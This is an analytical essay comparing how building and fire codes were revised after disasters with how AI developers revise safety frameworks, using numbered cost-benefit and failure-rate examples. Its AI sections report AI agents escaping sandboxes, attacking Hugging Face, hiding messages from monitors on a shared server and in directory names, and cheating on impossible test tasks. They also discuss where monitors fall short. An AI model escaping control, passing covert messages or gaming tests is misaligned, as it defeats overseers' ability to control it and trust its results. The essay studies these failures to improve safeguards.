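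METR partly conceded the point. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with developers and that, when drafting and editing, it considered how to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. Some such influence is probably unavoidable while developers grant access voluntarily. But METR kept the right to describe what it hadn't seen, which gave it useful leverage. After its second draft noted that transcripts were missing, OpenAI produced them.

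The redactions did less damage than the readers feared, but they did remove some important details. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The noted redactions included details of how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. Those details are trade secrets, but someone would need them to write a clause on training. A developer could give such details to investigators in a confidential annex and let them state publicly whether the annex supports the company's explanation.

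The arrangement's main strength was its speed. METR published 28 days after reaching agreement with OpenAI, early enough for its findings to influence a revision. An agency with NIST's powers and NIST's slow pace would be of little use to a company that releases a new model every few months. Crash investigators publish preliminary facts within weeks and the probable cause much later. AI investigators could do the same, with a factual report after 30 days and a report on the cause after the reruns.

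METR's later agreement with Anthropic improves on its terms with OpenAI. Anthropic says the agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. But the access was still Anthropic's choice, made after the incidents. Developers could instead sign such agreements before any incident, with the investigator setting the scope and using another company's AI to read the transcripts. Unlike METR's remit at OpenAI, the scope should include the company's own decisions, such as how it responded to early warnings.

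## How long revision takes and where the time goes

More than three months after METR and OpenAI published their findings on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI still had no revised Preparedness Framework. Building rules, too, have often changed only years after investigators finished their work.

Revision has four stages. Somebody investigates a warning and reaches findings, somebody drafts a rule, a rule-making body publishes it, and a government gives it legal force. Speeding up one stage may not shorten the others, so it matters which stage takes the most time.

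### Four building cases

| Failure | Findings | Draft | New rule | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle factory fire, New York, 25 March 1911 | State commission's first report, 1912 | Work on a single code began in 1921 | NFPA's Building Exits Code, 1927 | Findings to draft, about 9 years |
| Hurricane Andrew, Florida, 24 August 1992 | Federal damage survey, December 1992 | State commission proposed a single code around the end of 1997 | Statewide code in force, 1 March 2002 | Findings to draft, about 5 years |
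| World Trade Center, 11 September 2001 | NIST's report, October 2005 | Proposals to the ICC, 2006 to 2008 | ICC's 2009 model codes | Failure to findings, about 4 years |
| Joplin tornado, Missouri, 22 May 2011 | NIST's report, March 2014 | Tornado chapter, written between 2014 and 2021 | National load standard (2022 edition), published December 2021 | Findings to finished draft, most of 7 years |

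The Triangle fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers, some of them behind a locked door. New York State had passed more than thirty factory laws by 1914, but a national standard took much longer. The NFPA appointed a committee in 1913, which studied other fatal fires and published separate standards on outside stairs (1916) and factories (1918). There was still no complete standard for exits in 1921, when the committee began combining its work into one code. It then circulated drafts for several years.

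Hurricane Andrew destroyed about 25,000 homes in and around Miami in 1992. Survey teams blamed the building code, careless construction, and weak inspection. The Miami area had a tougher code by 1994. The rest of Florida took longer because local governments chose their own codes. The governor did not appoint a commission to study the problem until 1996, the legislature passed the necessary law in 1998, and the statewide code took effect later than first planned.

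After the World Trade Center collapse, the investigation was the longest part of the revision process. New York City didn't wait for it to finish before passing its own law on tall buildings in 2004, which gave owners of older office towers until 2019 to install sprinklers.

The delay after the Joplin tornado, which killed 161 people, was more justified than Florida's because engineers had no accepted way to design an ordinary building against a tornado. NIST and its contractors had to map how strong a tornado wind to expect at a building in each part of the country, and engineers then had to turn those maps into loads on walls and roofs. The rule on storm shelters came sooner because a standard for them had existed since 2008. The ICC could therefore use its 2015 code to require shelters in new schools in the worst tornado areas.

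We can't estimate the typical revision lag from these four cases, because they are all famous and all ended in a new rule. The Lakanal House review would not appear in such a table, because officials never finished it. But in three of the four cases, the longest wait came after investigators had explained what went wrong and before anyone had finished the text of the new rule.

### From a published code to the law

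For three of the cases, the table stops at publication because the date of legal force varies by state or city. The NFPA drafted the Building Exits Code as a reference work that mixed requirements with advice, not as a law. The committee began rewriting it in enforceable language only after a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people in 1942.

American states and cities trail the model codes by very different amounts. California's current code, in force since January 2026, is based on the ICC's 2024 edition. New York City based its 2014 code on the 2009 edition and its 2022 code on the 2015 edition. FEMA estimated in 2020 that 65% of counties, cities and towns had not adopted modern building codes. Many of those places are small and build little, so the share of construction is a better measure. FEMA estimated that 30% of new construction was in places with no code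 or with one more than twenty years out of date.

Pennsylvania law at first required officials to adopt each new edition of the building codes, and they put the 2009 codes, including the Trade Center changes, into force on the last day of 2009. In 2011 the legislature began requiring approval from two-thirds of an advisory council before any changes were adopted. The state then stayed on the 2009 edition, with few exceptions, until October 2018. Most of the difference arose because disagreement now left the old code in place, whereas the new one had previously taken effect anyway.

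An AI developer skips this stage, at least for its own framework, which applies as soon as the company adopts it. A fair comparison of its speed with the building cases therefore covers only the time up to publication.

### The Crans-Montana fire

A rule can also exist in one country for decades without protecting people in another. Early on 1 January 2026, a fire at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss ski resort of Crans-Montana, killed more than 40 people, many of them teenagers. Swiss prosecutors said sparklers on champagne bottles had apparently ignited the foam on the basement ceiling.

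In 2003, fireworks ignited foam at The Station, a nightclub in Rhode Island, and the fire killed 100 people. Indoor fireworks or flares later set fire to ceilings or their linings at clubs in Buenos Aires in 2004 (194 dead), Perm in Russia in 2009 (more than 150), Santa Maria in Brazil in 2013 (242), Bucharest in 2015 (64) and Kočani in North Macedonia in 2025 (about 60). Each disaster made news around the world, so other countries had heard about the danger, but the American requirement for sprinklers in existing nightclubs never became a general European rule.

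A stricter rule might not have been enough in Crans-Montana. Within a week of the fire, the municipality admitted that it had not inspected the bar since 2019, although the rules required annual inspections. Some of the lag therefore came after the rule was adopted, because officials did not apply it. The list of fires also can't show how often the lesson from one fire goes unlearned elsewhere, because a club that removed its foam in 2004 and avoided a disaster would not be on it.

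News of AI incidents spreads much faster, but the results are equally mixed. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records within two days, but AISI still began a hacking exercise with open internet access four days after the disclosure.

### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the escaped agents on 19 July, which is a convenient date to count from.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 19 July |
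|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework | 30 |
| 26 August | Technical report on the intrusion | 38 |
| 1 September | Astra rated Critical under the existing framework | 44 |
| 16 September | Framework for reporting misalignment | 59 |
| 28 September | First guidelines for safety cases | 71 |
| 18 November | Account of risk management from training to release | 122 |
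| 5 December | Still no new Preparedness Framework on the public record | 139 |

OpenAI published its findings 38 days after it began investigating on 19 July, which is very quick compared with investigations of building failures. NIST took four years for the World Trade Center. But counting from 19 July understates OpenAI's delay, because some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet around 26 May. The investigation began about 54 days later, a longer period than the investigation itself took.

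Since August most of the time has gone into drafting, as it did after three of the four building failures. When OpenAI announced the revision, it said it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it intended to involve outside organisations, but it set no date. Much of the text needed replacing because most of it dated from 2023, as Axios reported. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called the framework "a living document" in April 2025, but by December 2026 the company had gone almost twenty months without publishing a new version.

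OpenAI meanwhile published several pieces of what a new framework might contain. Its September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, concern safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI now believes a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases and is still writing a framework to codify the practices.

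The November account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides the safeguards into three groups, for research, for use inside the company and for release. Training takes place in environments with no internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can halt the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it come before the order, so they still need their own time limits.

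OpenAI finished other documents during these months. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, including a revised Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI gave the framework a lower priority, because different people may have written the Model Spec, and it may have been easier to revise.

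The delay had its largest effect on Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The existing framework listed no safeguards for that level, so it gave OpenAI the least guidance when the company decided to release the model. A revision published in 2027 may fill that gap well, but it will come too late for Astra's release.

At the end of November OpenAI also proposed shared limits on how far developers may push their models before proving that their safeguards work. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal left open both the first limit and the evidence needed to pass it. If OpenAI waits for other companies to agree on both before finishing its own framework, drafting could take much longer.

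### How far models move during a review

One way to judge a delay of 139 days is by how much AI models change in the meantime. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

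If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it doubles 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3⅓ times in a year, growing by a factor of about ten. In three years it doubles exactly ten times, growing by a factor of 1,024. The last column of the table uses the slower doubling time of about seven months that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025.

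| Time between revisions | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 139 days | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times | 35 times |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in METR's November results, and a thousand times that is nearly fourteen years of full-time work. Nobody has tested whether the measure is meaningful at such lengths. It is uncertain even for today's longer tasks, because for the January version METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest take.

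The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But even a 10% error in either direction compounds, so the yearly growth factor could be anywhere from 8 to 13 and the three-year factor from about 550 to 2,200.

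A more serious objection is that AI's progress on tests may not match its progress in the workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, the table overstates how quickly a framework goes out of date in practice.

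Task length doesn't measure risk either. Risk also depends on what a model can access, who is watching it and what it does when it gets stuck, so a model that can work ten times longer isn't ten times as dangerous. Risk can also rise while task length stays the same. OpenAI's agents became a greater threat in 2026 when they found a server where they could leave one another messages, and a test of a single model's task length would not have detected that.

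Even going by the slower column, a three-year review cycle looks too long for any clause tied to what models can do. A yearly review might be enough for a rule about who approves a release, which doesn't depend much on the model, but a list of safeguards against a model's hacking skills could be badly out of date after twelve months.

### Delay that improves a rule

Some of the time in these cases went into improving the rule. If engineers had set tornado loads in 2012, they would have had to guess at the wind speeds, and any error would have affected every school built to the rule. A quick revision can also miss part of the cause. The guidance issued after the Knowsley Heights fire did, and a framework based on Anthropic's first diagnosis would have done the same.

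OpenAI argues similarly against making safety cases compulsory yet. It doubts that developers can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If a framework required a safety case before anyone knew what a good one looked like, staff would learn to produce documents that passed review.

Public comment is worth waiting for too. People affected by a rule often know things its authors don't. But they need a draft to comment on, and OpenAI had not published one by early December. Whatever outside organisations told the company privately, everyone else had to guess the draft's contents from blog posts. OpenAI would have used the same weeks better by publishing a rough draft in September.

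Testing is also much quicker for AI than for buildings. A developer can rerun an incident hundreds of times in a few days, whereas engineers may wait years for another tornado to strike an instrumented building. The need for evidence therefore justifies a delay of weeks or a few months, but not the three and a half years in which Florida had findings and no commission, or the weeks in which OpenAI's staff knew about the message board and nobody investigated it.

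OpenAI has itself argued against waiting for perfect policy, though it was addressing legislators. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and warned that the greater risk was waiting too long to take a first step. The piece was written three weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite of its own safety framework. The argument applies at least as well to that framework, which OpenAI can change without anybody else's vote.

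### Three ways to save time

A fixed deadline is the simplest remedy. On 5 September OpenAI promised rules on disclosing misbehaviour within weeks, and it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* eleven days later. The Preparedness Framework had no deadline and was still unfinished 109 days after the announcement. It is a larger document, so the deadline explains only part of the difference.

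Deadlines are also easy to miss, as the British government showed with its fire guidance before Grenfell. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that a deadline works better when something happens automatically once it passes. OpenAI could have announced in August that, if it had no new framework by 30 November, it would be bound by its latest published guidelines until it had one. The company would then have had a reason to finish on time and to write the guidelines carefully, though staff might have made them vague in case they became binding.

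A standing drafting group saves the time it takes to appoint one. The NFPA's committee on places of assembly could meet three weeks after the Station fire because it already existed. Florida had no body responsible for a statewide code in 1992, and it spent years creating one. The Florida Building Commission has since issued a new edition of the code about every three years.

OpenAI had a team dedicated to its Preparedness Framework, but whether the team still exists is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and that OpenAI said the team remained. Either OpenAI broke up its experts on the framework just before it needed to rewrite it, or it kept a standing team and the rewrite still wasn't quick. In either case, the company could help by naming who is responsible for the draft.

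The third remedy is to move the details into an annex that the company can change without reopening the whole framework. Building codes do this by referring to separate technical standards. Florida's 2023 code, for example, draws mostly on the International Code Council's 2021 edition but refers to the 2022 load standard, so the state did not have to wait for the council to adopt that standard.

OpenAI's main framework would keep the capability thresholds, the conditions for halting development and the names of the bodies that decide. The annex would hold details that go out of date quickly, such as which runs need monitoring, how soon staff must respond to an alert and how to isolate a sandbox. OpenAI already expects to update its Frontier Governance Framework separately, as its processes and the law change.

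Readers may not know whether an annex binds the company, as with the September guidelines and the November account, so the main framework has to name the annex and require staff to follow it. A company could also use an annex to weaken its safeguards without much notice. To prevent that, the framework could let staff tighten the annex at once but require the full approval procedure, with published reasons, before they loosen it.

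An annex would probably have saved OpenAI the most time of the three, because much of the text already existed. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts existed by August, and the requirements for isolated sandboxes were in the same announcement. OpenAI could have put both into a binding annex that month and kept working on the harder question of what a Critical model requires.

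## Deciding how much to change

A rule drafted quickly after an incident can be far too strict, or so narrow that it prevents only an exact repeat of the failure. To avoid both mistakes, the people revising a framework need to estimate how much more dangerous the activity now looks and how much the extra safety is worth.

### How far one failure should move an estimate

Suppose a developer expects its models to cause one serious failure per 100 model-years, where a model-year is one model running for one year. A failure then happens within 10 model-years. How far the developer should raise its estimate depends on how much evidence it had for the old one.

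Statisticians often describe a belief about a failure rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape *a* and a rate *b*. The earlier evidence is roughly equivalent to observing *a* failures in *b* model-years, so the estimate starts at *a*/*b*. After *k* more failures in *T* more model-years, the estimate becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *T*).

| Earlier evidence | Estimate before | After one failure in 10 model-years | After 10 model-years without a failure |
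|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*a* = 10, *b* = 1,000) | 0.01 | 11/1,010, about 0.011 | about 0.0099 |
| Weak (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 10) | 0.01 | 1.1/20 = 0.055 | 0.005 |

The new estimate is an average of the old rate, 0.01, and the rate just observed, 0.1, weighted by the number of model-years behind each. With strong evidence (1,000 model-years behind the old rate), the latest 10 model-years raise the estimate only to about 0.011. With weak evidence (10 model-years), the two rates count equally and the estimate rises to 0.055. A developer that had less evidence should therefore raise its estimate more after one failure.

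A developer should also be ready to reverse a change. If the developer with weak evidence goes another 30 model-years without a failure, its estimate falls from 0.055 to 0.022. A developer that adopts a strict rule on thin evidence should therefore set a date to recalculate its estimate.

AI developers will usually be closer to the weak row. Each new model differs from the last, so a good record with older models should be treated as shorter than it is. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful when models keep getting better at hacking.

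People can also get the counts wrong. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared a message board and mostly ran on one model, so this was much closer to one failure than to 700. A developer that starts counting model-years shortly before an incident will get an alarming rate even if the true rate is low. It should count all the time its models have spent doing the kind of work involved in the incident.

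### Comparing cost with harm avoided

By the simplest test, a rule is worth adopting if it costs less than the harm it prevents, which is the number of failures avoided multiplied by the harm each would do. Suppose a developer runs 20 models, each failure does $50 million of damage in total to everyone affected, and a proposed rule would halve the failure rate for $10 million a year.

With strong earlier evidence, the rule prevents about 0.11 failures a year (20 × 0.011 × ½), worth about $5 million, which is less than the rule costs. With weak earlier evidence, it prevents 0.55 failures a year, worth $27.5 million, and the developer should adopt it. Two careful companies with different earlier evidence could therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same rule after the same incident.

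The least certain number in such a calculation is usually the "half", since nobody knows how well a new safeguard works until it has been in use for a while. The cost is also hard to estimate, because much of it can fall on people who have no part in the decision, as happened in England after the Grenfell Tower fire.

### England's cladding advice

In December 2019 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) introduced a form called EWS1, on which a qualified assessor records whether a building's outside walls need work to resist fire. Lenders could use it when somebody wanted to buy a flat in a block taller than 18 metres (about six storeys). In January 2020 the government published its Consolidated Advice Note, which extended its advice on outside walls to residential blocks of every height.

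Lenders and valuers then began asking for many more EWS1 forms and used inconsistent criteria to decide when to ask, according to RICS's *EWS1 consultation summary and response*. Too few assessors had the right insurance to complete the forms. The Housing Ombudsman's *Guidance note on cladding* says that where nobody could confirm a wall was safe, some surveyors valued the flat at £0, which effectively stopped the owner from selling or remortgaging. Which?'s *Scammers hijack EWS1 process with fake cladding inspection forms* (2020) reported that one in eight estate agents surveyed had seen a chain of linked house sales collapse over the forms.

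The government soon had doubts about the advice. It revised the note to stress that only blocks with cladding needed the form, and later put £700,000 into training assessors, according to the trade magazine Building. In August 2020 the housing ministry told Which? that independent experts saw "no evidence of a systemic risk of fire in blocks of flats". In July 2021 the government promised to withdraw the note, and Dame Judith Hackitt, who had led the review of building safety after Grenfell, described the effect on residents as "in many cases unnecessary". The government withdrew the note in January 2022, two years after publishing it.

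Officials blamed how people had read the note. The Leasehold Advisory Service (2022) said readers had taken it to mean every building with cladding needed repair, whatever its height. That account slightly understates the government's responsibility, since its own note had removed the height limit.

There was a real reason for removing it. In November 2019, fire had spread through the cladding of a student block in Bolton that was just under 18 metres tall. Everyone escaped, but this near miss showed that 18 metres was not a safe dividing line. In RICS's *Basis for decision* (2021), lenders and valuers also reported that neither the forms they saw nor the attitude of buildings insurers gave them reason to assume that lower blocks would escape expensive repairs. They would probably keep using the RICS criteria even if the government and RICS both withdrew their guidance.

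So the advice was not to blame for all the blocked sales, because some reflected real repair bills. The lenders' evidence supports inspecting low blocks with suspect cladding, but it is a poor argument for advice that covered every block before there were enough assessors. The government could have started with the tallest blocks and the most dangerous materials, then extended the advice to other blocks as assessors became available.

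### Second staircases and the approval queue

Grenfell Tower had a single staircase, which filled with smoke. In March 2024 the government published guidance calling for a second staircase in new blocks of flats over 18 metres, to apply from 30 September 2026. Earlier English guidance had let builders put up much taller blocks with only one.

A strong argument for this rule is that if a fire spreads beyond one flat, hundreds of people may have to come down the same stairs that firefighters are climbing. English fire planning relied on the fire burning itself out in one flat while other residents stayed in theirs. Adding a staircase to a finished tower is also close to impossible, so a design mistake can last for decades. But a second staircase takes up space on every floor, which can determine whether anyone builds on a small site at all.

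England also changed who approves tall buildings. Since 2023 developers have needed permission from a new Building Safety Regulator before starting work, at a stage known as Gateway 2. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building. In August 2025 the median decision took 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026).

Things have improved since. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported a median of 22 weeks for new buildings between April and June 2026, with 89% approved. But developers hurried to apply before a new levy began on 1 October. By autumn the regulator had 183 live applications covering 39,843 homes, up from 138 applications in the earlier figures, according to its *Building control approval application data*.

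An earlier edition of the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* quotes the regulator's chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, as insisting that "speed can never come at the cost of safety". This is a fair defence of delays to a new tower, because nobody lives in it yet. Some applications are also poor. The trade body FIS (2026) reported that 47% of those received between May and August were invalid or withdrawn, though most of these concerned work inside existing buildings. Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* described nearly 5,600 homes standing empty while they waited for final approval. The regulator replied that the delayed projects were mostly older ones with "significant safety issues".

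The defence doesn't work for repairs. Between April and June 2026, the median wait for safety approval to repair the outside of a building was 35 weeks, longer than the wait for approval to build a new one. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports that a House of Lords committee criticised the delays for keeping residents in unsafe buildings longer. The delays also damaged the finances of new high-rise housing.

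AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a framework requires a reviewer to certify every change to a training environment, the fix for a known flaw will have to wait in the same queue as every other change. Safety fixes need a faster route, with a full review afterwards if necessary.

### Retesting an old rule

While England was increasing the number of staircases it required, several American states were reducing theirs. The American rule goes back to 1860, when a fire spread up the only staircase in a New York apartment building, which was wooden, and killed ten people. New York began requiring a second way out that year. Most American codes now require two staircases in apartment buildings of more than three storeys.

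Builders have since added sprinklers, self-closing doors and fire-resistant walls. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Small Single-Stairway Apartment Buildings Have Strong Safety Record* (2025) was the first published American attempt to test with data whether a second staircase still saves lives in a small building with all of these. New York City allows a single staircase in buildings of up to six storeys if the floors are small. Pew's researchers, working with the Center for Building in North America, collected data on 347 fatal home fires in the city from November 2012 to March 2024. They found each address and used land records to work out which buildings had one staircase.

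They identified 4,440 modern single-stair buildings of four to six storeys. Two fires in these buildings killed three people over 617,801 occupant-years (an occupant-year is one person living there for one year), or 4.9 deaths per million occupant-years. All other homes in the city had 465 deaths over 102.5 million occupant-years, or 4.5 per million. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.91).

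With only three deaths, however, the 95% confidence interval around the single-stair rate runs from about 1 to 14 per million, so the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the city's average to three times that average. The comparison group also includes old buildings without sprinklers, which makes single-stair buildings look safer. A better comparison would be with modern buildings that have two staircases. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) puts the national death rate in modern apartment buildings at 1.2 per million in 2023. New York's single-stair buildings appear to have a higher rate, but one year of national figures is hard to compare with eleven years from one city.

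The details of the two fires are more persuasive than the rates. One killed a woman in a first-floor flat. The other killed a couple on the top floor of a building illegally divided into extra flats, where a resident had been sleeping beside a lit candle and a space heater. Neither fire appears to have put smoke into the staircase, so a second staircase would probably have saved nobody.

Pew estimates that a second staircase adds $190,000 to $380,000 to the cost of a small six-storey building that would otherwise cost $3 million. If the building has 12 flats and lasts 50 years, its residents will live there for a total of about 1,460 person-years. At 4.9 fire deaths per million person-years, the expected number of deaths over that time is 0.007. Even if the second staircase prevented every fire death, it would cost at least $27 million per life saved. The US Department of Transportation values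 a life at about $14 million when judging its own rules. If the death rate is at the top of its confidence interval, the cost per life saved falls to about $9 million. A rule requiring the staircase therefore passes the test only if these buildings are much more dangerous than they appear and the staircase prevents nearly every death. This calculation omits the benefits of fewer injuries and safer firefighters, as well as the value of the floor space that the staircase takes up.

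The staircase rule can also cause harm that a code committee could easily miss. If it stops a small building from going up, the people who would have lived there may stay in older, more dangerous homes. Pew found 7.7 deaths per million residents in older apartments, compared with 1.2 in modern ones. Pew wants more housing built, so it has a reason to favor this argument, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

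Fire services still object to single-stair buildings. A hose holds the stairwell door open and lets smoke in, so firefighters prefer to send hoses up one staircase and bring residents down another. The IAFF, the firefighters' union, reports in *Deadly Manhattan fire exposes dangers of single-stair apartment design* (2026) that a fire in a Manhattan apartment building on 4 May 2026 killed three people and trapped residents in its only stairwell. How far this fire undermines Pew's conclusion depends on whether the building had the sprinklers and doors that the buildings in Pew's sample had.

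Dutch evidence gives the objection some support. Fire deaths in single-stair blocks were about average, but firefighters had to rescue more people from them, which a count of deaths alone would not show. Requiring self-closing doors on flats would be far cheaper than adding another staircase, and consultants to the Dutch government found that it could cut the risk of needing rescue by up to 76%.

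Since 2024 seven states, including Colorado, Texas and Tennessee, have moved to allow some midrise buildings with one staircase, according to Newser's *2-Staircase Apartment Complexes Are Slowly Vanishing*. England's new limit is 18 metres, or about six storeys, which is also New York's limit. England and the United States started from opposite extremes, and their height limits are now converging.

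### Florida's condominium law

In Florida the dispute was mostly about when owners had to pay. After the collapse of Champlain Towers South, the state passed a law in May 2022 requiring structural inspections of condominium buildings of three or more storeys, generally once they reached 30 years. Owners' associations also had to commission a study of what major repairs would cost, and save for them. Owners had been able to vote every year to save nothing, and many did. The law ended that choice for structural items in budgets adopted from the end of 2024.

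Owners' associations that had saved little for decades suddenly had to catch up. Monthly fees rose sharply, some owners on fixed incomes could not pay them, and flats in older buildings became harder to sell.

The history of Champlain Towers is the best defence of the law. In 2018 an engineer reported major damage to the concrete below the pool deck. The owners argued about the bill and didn't approve repairs until April 2021, about two months before the collapse. The approved repairs cost roughly $15 million, or about $110,000 for each of the building's 136 flats. An association that had been saving for thirty years could have started work much sooner.

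The law may not have addressed the main fault, though, if NIST is right to suspect the design of the pool deck. An inspector looking for cracks and rust can miss a beam that is in good condition but too small.

In June 2025 the state eased the law but kept the inspections. It gave associations another year, until the end of 2025, to finish their studies, and raised the cost threshold for including an item in the reserves from $10,000 to $25,000. Associations could borrow to meet the reserve requirement, and those recently inspected could pause their reserve contributions for up to two annual budgets to pay for the recommended repairs.

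This was a better correction than England's withdrawal of its cladding advice. Most of the money was for repairs that the buildings would need eventually, so the burden came mainly from when the law required the money, and the legislature changed that. A developer that finds a new safeguard too expensive should likewise identify what makes it expensive before dropping it.

### Ronan Point and rules for a class of failures

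Overcorrection can also mean preparing too carefully for a repeat of the last disaster. On 16 May 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in east London, brought down one corner of the building and killed five people. The explosion was fairly minor and the block was barely two months old, according to the London Museum's *Built to fail*. Builders had assembled the block from large concrete panels. When the blast pushed out the walls of one flat, the floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight brought down the floors below.

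Building's *What went wrong and why* recounts that the official inquiry found the extent of the collapse was "inherent in the design" and that many other panel-built blocks probably had the same weakness. Renée Short, an MP, wanted to ban gas in tall blocks and pointed out that France had done so. A ban would not have fixed the weakness, because a lorry, a bomb or a bad storm could also have removed a wall.

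The government's amendment to the Building Regulations therefore applied to damage from any cause. A designer of a new building of five or more storeys had to imagine removing each structural part in turn. The rest of the building had to carry the load by another path, so that any collapse stayed within a limited area and a few storeys. If no other path was possible, the part had to withstand an extra pressure of 5 pounds per square inch. The amendment came into force on 1 April 1970 and replaced advice the ministry had sent to councils in 1968, according to Hansard (1970), the record of Parliament.

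Three weeks before that, MPs debated whether to annul it, and their objections, recorded in Hansard (1970), resemble those made in AI policy debates. Austen Albu put the cost at £18 million to £20 million and argued that the money would save far more lives in the health service. Nicholas Ridley, a civil engineer, complained that civil servants had "plucked" the figure of 5 pounds "out of the air" and that designers got no credit for adding vents to release an explosion. The Institution of Structural Engineers had already worried, in *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969), that the government was taking the evidence on gas explosions too "literally".

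Reginald Freeson, the minister, replied that the rule covered damage "however it is caused". He conceded that the pressure figure came from the Ronan Point inquiry because there was no other research, and said the ministry could change it when there was. He thought the rule would cost little or nothing if architects planned for it from the start. He suspected that the £18 million came from the cost of strengthening existing blocks. He had no full calculation either, only a few examples that his staff had examined.

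Freeson was right on the main question. The requirement that a building survive the loss of a part has outlasted panel-built towers, and England later extended it in a graded form to smaller buildings. But Ridley had a point about the number, because provisional figures tend to stay once designers have built their methods around them. More than half a century later, English guidance still uses the metric equivalent of that number, 34 kilonewtons per square metre.

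### From one message board to unmonitored tools

OpenAI's first repairs in July 2026 dealt only with the holes that agents had already used. When the agents rebuilt their message board, they encoded the messages in directory names instead of writing them in files, so a rule against leaving notes in files on that server would have been useless within days.

OpenAI's August requirement is much closer to the 1970 amendment. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The rule would apply equally to an agent that found a stranger's wallet or got into a government website during a test, because its wording doesn't mention message boards, package servers or ExploitGym.

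| What went wrong | Rule fitted to the event | Rule for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Agents left notes on a package server | Stop agents from writing files there | Monitor every run in which a capable model uses tools, and check every shared service for ways to pass messages |
| Agents cheated on impossible ExploitGym tasks | Remove those tasks | Give agents in any test a way to report that a task can't be done, and reward them for using it honestly |
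| Claude had internet access that its prompt denied | Correct that supplier's setup | Check isolation before every test, whoever runs it |

Monitoring alone would not be enough, because monitors can fail. Anthropic found that its own would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The more useful idea from Ronan Point is to assume that some part will fail and ask what happens next. OpenAI applied a version of this idea when it designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service doesn't, on its own, give an agent internet access. A framework could generalize this by requiring that no single failure of a sandbox, a monitor or a person can let a model reach outside systems.

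Collman and colleagues give another reason to write rules this way. They argue that guarding 99% of the possible routes may stop only 1% of attacks by a system that searches for gaps, because it will use the route that is left. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, comparing a developer that keeps patching the latest problem to someone "sitting on a time bomb". Both overstate the point for today's models, some of which gave up or declined to join in, but events on the July message board went much as they would have predicted.

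Broad rules can cover things that are already safe. Critics of the Ronan Point amendment objected that it covered steel-framed buildings that were mostly safe already. Freeson answered that a building which already complied would bear no extra burden. His answer also works for a sandbox rule, since a run that is already isolated passes at once, but not for monitoring, which uses computing power on harmless and dangerous runs alike.

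OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs about 20% as much as the computing it monitors. That is a large cost, but it is easy to test against the damage monitoring might prevent. Suppose the monitored work costs $100 million a year and monitoring costs $20 million. If the worst plausible failure would do $50 million of damage, monitoring has to prevent two failures every five years to pay for itself. However, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. For a failure costing $200 billion, monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of failure by one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether one believes such failures are possible.

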